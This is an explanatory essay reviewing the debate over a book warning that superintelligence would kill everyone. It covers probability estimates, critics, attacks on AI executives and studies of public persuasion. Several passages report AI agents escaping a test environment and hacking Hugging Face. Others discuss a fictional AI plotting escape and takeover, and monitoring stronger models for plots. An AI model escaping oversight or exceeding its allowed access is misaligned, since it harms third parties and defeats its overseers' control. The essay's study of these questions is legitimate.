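Collier replied in the comments, conceding that she had been careless in treating a full intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever smarter AIs, as essential to the book. But she still thought the story needed a sharp break with earlier systems, since Sable becomes able to plan its escape in one night. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Sable's new powers in the story come from three technical advances by its engineers, none of them far-fetched. Collier also doubted that intelligence alone could overcome every practical obstacle to taking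 over the world. The biologists she had asked were extremely skeptical that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow experiments.

Her more basic point was that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that current methods will fail, but had shown only that the methods might. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

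Harms seems right that gradual progress doesn't let anybody retry after a fatal mistake. But having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. A first solo parachute jump is also a single attempt, and most people survive it because their training carries over. Shlegeris used the dragon's keepers to argue about whether training on weaker AIs carries over too. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which was the sort of visible and survivable failure he expected people to learn from, but it doesn't show whether they will learn enough.

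### High, but not extremely high

The book disappointed the philosopher William MacAskill, who had expected stronger arguments. He set out his position more fully after Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a long reply to his short review. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1 to 10%. He favors doing everything that helps a bit, including technical work, regulation and ways of slowing AI down at the critical moment, and he said many of these are easy wins.

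MacAskill feared that the book would draw people away from the easy wins, or persuade them that humanity is doomed because no decades-long ban will ever happen. As an example of the harm he had in mind, he described trying in 2024 to interest a very rich person in funding AI safety. This person took the danger seriously and could have doubled the field's philanthropic budget. The conversation failed because they equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a dumb idea. MacAskill suspected that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was a big factor, but that is a guess about a single conversation.

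Bensinger replied that gradual progress makes survival likelier only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He took MacAskill to be assuming that alignment is fairly easy, there will be enough time, the careful companies won't blunder, the careless ones will behave or be stopped, and the winners will use their power well. Bensinger doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident that all five assumptions hold. That would leave at least a one in ten chance of ruin, and nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds. If the assumptions are independent, 90% confidence in all five requires about 98% confidence in each (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

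MacAskill denied holding several of these views. He also pointed out, correctly, that the book did not argue for a 10% chance of ruin and that he had not argued against one. Bensinger's calculation of 10% supports great alarm, but the book's argument requires a far higher figure. MacAskill accepted part of the criticism. He said that his review had lacked a sense of urgency, and that he was very happy to say that the current situation is crazy and that being able to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

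In a separate conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger said that agreement on such points mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50% or something worse. Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but he thought reviewers were entitled to judge the much stronger claim that the book emphasized.

### What MIRI has actually claimed

Part of the difficulty is that MIRI and its leaders have made several different statements, which don't all assume the same things:

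| Statement | What it assumes | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The book's title | Somebody builds superintelligence | Everyone dies |
| The book's full thesis | Somebody builds it with anything like current techniques and understanding | Everyone will die |
| MIRI's explainer for newcomers, 2025 | Researchers build it with anything like the field's current understanding or methods | Extinction is "the expected outcome" |
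| The same explainer | Governments don't respond soon and aggressively | Upward of 90% |
| Soares, October 2026 | Nothing in particular | More than 50% that humanity doesn't have ten years |

"The expected outcome" is milder than "will die", because in ordinary English people expect rain when they think it more likely than not. The 90% figure is stronger than it looks, because it already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. If AI can cause extinction only after somebody builds superintelligence, the chance of extinction once it exists must be at least 90%.

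In *The title is reasonable*, the LessWrong writer Raemon (2025) defended the book against the charge of exaggeration. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly believe the title, so they can't be accused of inflating their views. He also thought that many complaints missed the thesis, which is about building superintelligence with the present understanding of AI. Someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better by then hasn't contradicted it. Raemon was only about 60% confident that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence, and about 80% confident that the result would be an unrecoverable catastrophe.

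Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, replied that the book seemed to defend a probability above 98%, which he thought unreasonable for something so complicated and unfamiliar. He considered a figure above 20% highly defensible and thought it would justify many of the same actions. He expected thoughtful readers to attack the less defensible claim and put the book down. He still thought the book was probably doing more good than harm, and that its authors were acting reasonably given what they believe.

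Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, said the authors were using a motte and bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The modest claim is that superintelligence built directly with today's methods would kill everyone. The bold one is that everyone will die unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. Greenblatt thinks that if humans keep control, they will have enormous numbers of less powerful AIs before superintelligence, and that these could do much of the alignment research. Raemon conceded that his own defense had been a bit like a motte and bailey. Another reader didn't think the charge fitted, because most people have never heard of the danger and would happily approve projects to build superintelligence directly with today's methods.

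In the same discussion, Greenblatt roughly estimated the risks for a company that keeps racing and devotes 5% of its resources to preventing a takeover. The company would have about a 70% chance of failing to produce AIs trustworthy enough to hand safety research to if it used those resources as Greenblatt expected, and about a 25% chance if it used them ideally. Even with trustworthy AIs, Greenblatt saw about a 20% chance of losing control later. The chance of survival is therefore about 24% with the expected use of resources (0.3 × 0.8) and 60% with the ideal use (0.75 × 0.8). Greenblatt called the model badly oversimplified and later thought one of the inputs too gloomy. Still, someone can be very frightened and care about modest improvements, because in this model using the same resources better more than doubles the chance of survival.

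### Does "everyone dies" mean everyone?

Greenblatt also thought the title could be wrong even if AI did take over. Once an AI controlled the planet, keeping humans alive might take less than a billionth of its resources, the equivalent of under a tenth of a penny for a person worth $1 million. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore keep them alive. Greenblatt expected a takeover to kill most people on average, but put the chance that it would kill everyone at perhaps 30%.

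Soares answered that even if keeping humans alive took few resources, an AI would still need a reason to do it, and nobody knows how to give it one. He also uses "die" more broadly than its dictionary meaning. He would be content to tell a general audience that "we'd die" if an AI changed people as thoroughly as humans changed wolves into dogs, or sold digital copies of them to distant aliens. Greenblatt accepted most of that, but he thought it quite plausible that ordinary humans would live ordinary lives under an AI's control, which Soares thought very unlikely.

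Neither of them considers such a future good, but Greenblatt had practical reasons for arguing about it. He said that intelligent readers who spot one weak argument tend to dismiss the rest. People who know more about the subject, including employees of AI companies, can turn hostile when they might have been sympathetic, and those who agree with most of the message can't join in without adding caveats.

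Soares was surprised and sad that so many allies responded like this. He wanted them to say that the situation is insane and the world should stop, and then to mention their own more hopeful plans. Another commenter thought the two sides were judging the book against different goals. It should have dealt with the best counterarguments if it was meant to contribute to a debate, but to move the public it had to overcome readers' wish to do nothing, and careful hedging might have left them thinking that experts disagree and everything will probably be fine.

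### Better than even

Soares's estimate in October 2026 sounds more modest than the book. Asked in a podcast interview whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point." A person can believe both this and the title, since the forecast also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 55% chance of arriving within ten years and a 95% chance of killing everyone soon afterward:

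P(death within ten years) = P(arrival within ten years) × P(death, given arrival) = 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52

On these numbers, the chance of surviving the decade is about 48%. Of those 48 points, 45 come from superintelligence not arriving by then, and fewer than 3 come from it arriving and sparing people. Someone who believes this will naturally put nearly all their effort into delaying it.

With the same 55% chance of arrival, Raemon's 60% gives a total of 33%, and the 20% that Nanda considers easy to defend gives 11%. So people can agree about how fast AI is moving and still make very different forecasts. Soares gave only the total, which doesn't show how certain he is of the title's claim, because a 75% chance of arrival and a 70% chance of death also come to about 52%.

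### How the press reported it

Soares's comments reached most people through news stories about his retirement savings. A summary in Gioino's report for Fortune said that he puts the odds at "better than even", and the report quoted his remark that he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. The less precise headline said that he hadn't added to his retirement account in a decade because he's an "AI kills all humans guy". He had used that phrase to explain that he worries about extinction rather than lost jobs, not to say how sure he is that it will happen.

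The next day, Wilkins (2026) covered the same interview for Futurism in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*. The headline and summary made Soares sound more certain than the article did. The headline continued "Because He's So Sure We're All Going to Die", and the summary mentioned "the certainty of an AI apocalypse". But Wilkins writes in the first sentence that Soares thinks AI is "more likely than not" to wipe out humanity within ten years, and later quotes him saying it isn't inevitable.

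Wilkins misrepresented the critics too. He wrote that they had noted that there was no consensus that an AI apocalypse is even possible, and linked to Collier's review. Collier doesn't doubt that one is possible, but she objected to the claim that superintelligence "will" cause it. She reports widespread agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, and says she is worried herself.

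Headline writers also sharpen what cautious people say, so the book's title is only partly to blame. But the title already leaves out "probably". Soares argued in his essay on courage that speakers should say how dire the situation looks to them. By that rule, someone who puts the chance of death at 95 or 99% can use the title honestly, just as people shout warnings about poison. Raemon, who puts it at 60%, would be exaggerating if he offered the same words as his own forecast. The title doesn't fit everyone at MIRI equally well either, since Harms wrote that he and some of his colleagues are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

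A blunt statement honestly reports a belief only if it conveys the speaker's uncertainty as well as their alarm. Raemon thinks the book's title meets this standard, because the book states its conditions and the supplement says how certain its authors are. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond those conditions, and so make a prediction about the actual future that they haven't justified.

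## Critics who think extinction warnings distract or do harm

Shlegeris, Collier and Greenblatt wanted MIRI to claim less but agreed that people should hear about the danger. Other critics reject the message itself. Some think extinction by AI is too speculative to guide policy. Others think the warnings do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, making AI companies look powerful, or pushing frightened people toward despair or violence.

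### An unproven thesis

The book compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus, reviewing it for Lawfare, replied that such comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book's online supplement lists ways a superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus countered that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would be developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also doubted the comparison between training and evolution, because no engineer oversaw evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes.

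Even a misaligned AI might fail to take over. Kraus suggested that cheap language models could check a stronger system's memory and messages for signs of a plot, and that laboratories could guard their models better than Sable's makers do in the book. Billions of other AI agents might also obstruct it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. That answer depends on their argument that alignment is very hard, so it adds little for readers who doubt it.

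Kraus also asked what will happen before the first superhuman system. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found this implausible. By late 2026 California's safety law was in force and the public knew that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so people have already noticed more than they do in the story. They may still not do enough about it, and the supplement gives a gloomy view of how well humanity responds to shocks.

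Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Suppose that requires three independent things: alignment fails, the AI wins, and nothing prevents it beforehand. Each would need a probability of about 99.83% (0.9983³ ≈ 0.995). If each had a probability of 70%, the combined probability would be 34%. Kraus called Yudkowsky's confidence premature but added that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

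*The end is nigh*, Ball's (2025) review for The Spectator, was much ruder. He granted that the book explains current AI well, but thought it skipped to extinction without showing why safeguards would fail. He also noticed that in one parable after another, a skeptic scoffs at a wiser character and soon dies horribly. The book does devote chapters to the steps he found missing, but they rely heavily on comparisons such as parables, which can illustrate a claim without giving readers a reason to believe it.

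Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), AI developers whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world, also complained of a lack of evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputed every step in the argument that self-improving AI leads to lethal misalignment. However, he took MIRI's book to predict disaster within a decade, and the book gives no such date.

Better evidence would show whether safety methods that work on one AI still work on a much more capable one. Companies can check this between successive models, but no test on existing systems can show whether the methods would work on a superintelligence. These reviewers are therefore right that the thesis is unproven. A halt could still be sensible even if extinction is much less likely than Yudkowsky thinks, a possibility Ball doesn't consider.

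### Present harms

In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A week later The Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies judge risks, quotes both pieces and replies to the editorial.

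A House of Lords committee in Britain also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in rich countries worry about future suffering and overlook people elsewhere whom technology already harms, for instance through disinformation in Kenya.

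Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

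Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
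|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
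| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one result suggests that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. People in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

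Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went too far in taking the experiment to show that the distraction charge is simply untrue. People answering a survey can rate every danger highly, but editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The critics are mostly worried about how that space and time are used, and testing their claim would require records of news coverage, research money and bills over several years. California offers a small piece of such evidence, because the debate over SB 1047 did not stop Newsom from signing the bills on known risks that he cited in his veto message.

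The experiment is also awkward for MIRI, because Soares makes the reverse of the critics' argument, that talk of deepfakes or bioweapons takes attention away from extinction. If people can worry about several dangers at once, his argument is weaker too.

### Free advertising

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in 2023 that talk of human extinction draws attention away from real harm. Critics who share this view add that such talk benefits technology companies, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful and perhaps like a good investment.

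Some people suspect that AI executives don't mean what they say about extinction. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay otherwise hostile to Yudkowsky's movement, quotes Jacob Coxon, who wrote when he left Anthropic that his colleagues' fear "is not a marketing stunt". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a blog post from 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

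Sincere warnings can still work as advertising. MIRI sells no AI and wants governments to shut the industry down, but an investor could believe its claims about how powerful AI will become and ignore the warning of extinction. Something like this seems to have happened early on. According to Transformer's review of the book, Greg Brockman was an avid reader of Yudkowsky before he co-founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky also introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, their first major backer. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence, and Ball reports that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

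Altman may not be impartial here, since he runs a company that Yudkowsky wants to stop. The introductions are harder to dismiss, but nobody knows how much later the race would have started without them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that individuals hardly matter to AI progress, because if one researcher missed a discovery, another would make it a few months later. By that reasoning, his introductions made little difference, and critics who hold him responsible have to believe that a few people can matter a great deal.

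He used to write mainly for technically minded readers, some of whom could found a laboratory, but MIRI now addresses voters and officials. An official might still conclude that America must build superintelligence before China does. Critics could support the charge with testimony from founders, investors or officials that warnings led them to build or buy. Such testimony exists for the early years, but critics have mostly asserted the charge without evidence for the campaign since 2023.

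### Despair and military force

People who hear that they will almost certainly die may give up. Ladish made a similar complaint about the "death with dignity" post in 2022. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists "mortality avoidance", or avoiding thoughts of one's own death, among the barriers to engaging people with extinction. But avoiding such thoughts is different from despair. To find out whether the book causes despair, researchers would have to measure readers' hopelessness before they read it and again months afterward. Hoes and Gilardi did not include hopelessness among the 19 outcomes they recorded.

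Ball thought that a treaty backed by military strikes had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war that would itself kill everyone. He doubted that the superpowers would trust one another, or that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea.

Yudkowsky uses North Korea as an example himself. In his version, the United States and China are both terrified, and diplomats tell North Korea to close an unmonitored data center or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doesn't expect nuclear retaliation, because North Korea's leaders would know how that would end for them. He also thinks that plain threats prevent wars, and that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler mistook polite British warnings for weakness. This answers Ball only if the United States and China already agree, and is little help if one of them refuses to sign.

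### Attacks and threats

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, he had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during a dispute in which he allegedly assaulted another leader of the group. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. A statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* says that activists who knew him had alerted the AI companies' security staff.

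At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and set a gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman.

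Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and as of July his preliminary hearing was scheduled for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Other incidents that spring had a weaker connection to concerns about extinction, or no established one. Gunfire hit Altman's home within three days of the first attack, but *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of a councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a man who slipped into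 Anthropic's lobby to warn that an executive was "going to be killed". It also described a rejected or would-be employee who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff and framed this as punishment for a theft.

### Who got the blame

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the firebombing "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies,'" slightly misquoting the book's title (Wright, 2026, *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Condemning violence afterward doesn't answer her objection, because she isn't accusing anyone of wanting it.

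There is evidence of a connection. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a fiercely partisan article, says that Moreno-Gama recommended the book four months before the attack. But he had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack, well over a year before the book came out, so the book can't have started his interest. Garry's List also says he held six "community roles" in PauseAI, while PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) counts 34 messages from him and rejects the description of him as one of its activists. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a role on Discord may be only a label on an account. He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there when told it would.

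Wright thought that writers are not to blame for crimes they never encouraged, but that it is legitimate to ask which kinds of speech make crimes more likely. He saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight as a cause than the impression that rich people were keeping such arguments from a fair hearing, and he cited Brockman's $50 million gift to a political group that fights AI regulation. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described the firebombing as another step in a quiet escalation of anti-technology violence over several years, which makes one book a less likely explanation. Altman and other executives had also been warning of extinction.

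### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied the same month that law differs from private violence. He argued that people can know in advance which actions will bring lawful force upon them and avoid those actions, but nobody can predict or avoid a lone attacker. He pointed out that his TIME article had described states enforcing a treaty, and he accused opponents of inventing quotations about nuking data centers. He did not want Altman to have to fear any violence except lawful force that applies to everyone.

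But he mostly argued that attacks wouldn't work. If one company closed, its researchers would go elsewhere and its rivals would buy the chips. He compared an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer, which doesn't help the child however certain the diagnosis is. He added that violence reduces public sympathy for a movement. The AI Daily Brief quoted Soares making a similar point, that killing for a cause makes leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

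An account on X called Accelerate Harder objected that believing violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. Mowshowitz met this objection by writing in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Yudkowsky had stressed futility because it should persuade even people who doubt his side's morals. But that argument depends on the forecast that violence won't work. One commenter under his essay suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten executives in general, a case that Yudkowsky's puppies example doesn't cover. Another came close to the inference that critics fear, writing that nobody should even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

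Yudkowsky agrees that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but he doesn't accept that leaders should stay silent because a disturbed person might hear them. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, asked for somewhat more. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026) that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that preventing radicalization has to be an active, continuing effort when the stakes sound this high.

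Testing Weiss-Blatt's claim would require comparing support for violence among people who have heard extinction warnings and similar people who haven't. The political scientist Robert Pape tracks how many Americans tolerate political violence, but not whether warnings about AI affect that number. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers, a category that includes disputes over noise and electricity bills. Moreno-Gama's alleged document is evidence that fear of extinction can be among an attacker's reasons, but it can't show how often that happens or whether he would have found another cause.

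## Whether blunt warnings persuade the public

MIRI's plan depends on many ordinary people hearing that superintelligence would probably kill them, believing it, and wanting their governments to act. Soares thinks listeners take the warning better than nervous advocates expect. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, but the most direct test of MIRI's own message took place on a single evening, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

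### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a public talk about the book at Harvard University. He summarized his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same survey before and after the event.

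For the main question, respondents picked one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers therefore cover more than extinction. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

About 180 people attended. The first survey was completed by 129 of them and the second by 113, and the researchers could match 89 who did both. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean gives a better idea of the size of the change, because the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle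 move up one range.

The audience also became somewhat more confident in its estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Didn't move | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
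| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing at all, moved up. All the groups arrived with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the event. This is encouraging for MIRI, which writes mostly for newcomers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have found more merit in Kestin's objections, such as that AIs trained on human writing might understand human values better. That would fit Buck Shlegeris's complaint that the book's authors often fail to persuade informed audiences. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and people who have studied a question for years don't usually change their minds in an hour.

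### The 3,734 to 1 figure

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. The calculation uses only the 35 people who changed their answers. If each of them had been equally likely to move up or down, the probability of any particular pattern of ups and downs would be (1/2)³⁵. The alternative is that each had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which is the value that best fits the result. The ratio of the two probabilities is:

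(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This ratio is a little high, because the calculation takes the 29 in 35 from the same data it is meant to explain. Averaging over every chance of moving up, from 0 to 100%, gives about 588 to 1. Either way, luck is a very poor explanation for so many people moving in the same direction.

The ratio leaves out the 54 people whose answers didn't change, and how far the others moved. It also doesn't show why the answers shifted. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people, but politeness toward a speaker still in the room would push the answers the same way, and an hour spent thinking about extinction might too. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to be polite but doesn't remove it.

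The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because they were unimpressed. There was no control group and no follow-up survey weeks later.

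The survey had no second audience that heard a milder talk, which is its most important omission for the dispute with moderates. An hour on bioterrorism, or on the more cautious forecasts of someone like William MacAskill, might have worried people just as much. The survey also had no question about a halt. The results are still evidence against the fear that blunt warnings drive listeners away, at least among those who choose to come.

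### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues directly compared messages about existential risk with messages on other themes, and existential risk came last overall. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, a month after the book came out, using 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs did best overall, and children also did very well. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

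The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They think a message as stark as the book's title catches people's attention but then triggers their defenses against thoughts of death. Their survey is weak evidence for that explanation, since people may have picked other messages because losing a job is easier to imagine. The method also ranks messages against one another, so one theme must rank last even if all six are persuasive. Choosing a message on a screen is also very different from writing to a politician.

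People in their own focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme may therefore worry many people but produce few campaigners.

Something like this may have happened to the PauseAI organizer whose appeal to artists brought in nobody. A newcomer who had advised campaigners to start with jobs and deepfakes became slightly less sure of that advice after hearing the organizer's story. PauseAI has since tried tying extinction to current events. When it protested against DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, it used signs, speeches and even a comic sketch to present extinction as a major reason to care.

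### Fear, hope and individual victims

An earlier experiment varied the tone of articles about AI risk while keeping their subject fairly constant. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the results, which come from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One dwelt on the danger, another emphasized promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

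The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk more than the other two articles did. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no statistically significant difference between them.

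This gives MIRI some support, since a pause is closer to what MIRI wants than a regulator is. But in 2023 Yudkowsky considered a six-month pause far too small a measure. There was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also asked readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. And the articles differed mainly in tone, whereas MIRI's warnings are blunt in their content.

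*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is hard to present as a story about one victim because it would kill everyone. Soares's suggested line, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", partly solves this problem by making the listener the victim.

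Even the short extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster.

This research lacks a trial in which some people get MIRI's full argument, others get a milder one, and both groups then say whether governments should halt frontier AI. MIRI could run one for much less than the cost of a cinema advertisement, and the results would help it decide what the advertisement should say.

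### A real incident

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that events can matter more than a speaker's choice of words. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message.

In the first round, in late July, the firm used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings about the future that had sounded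 like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

The August script also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't believed about themselves. So the improvement may not be entirely due to Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle with dangers that have no precedent, and that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public partly because viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The improvement still fits that view, since by August 2026 Hugging Face had given campaigners a small precedent for AI.

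Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing the hacking, then the possibility of catastrophe, and finally the rules that might help. This is close to the Center for AI Safety's advice to begin with the listener's own worries. Engagious assumed this order was right before it did the research, so its sessions can't show whether it works better than Soares's habit of naming the largest danger first.

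Participants in the first round supported all six policies the firm described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, similar to the off-switch MIRI asks for. Duleba wrote in 2024 that lawmakers would pass strong enough laws if and only if they understood that AI could kill everyone. The public, at least, seems willing to accept a fair amount of regulation without believing that AI could do so.

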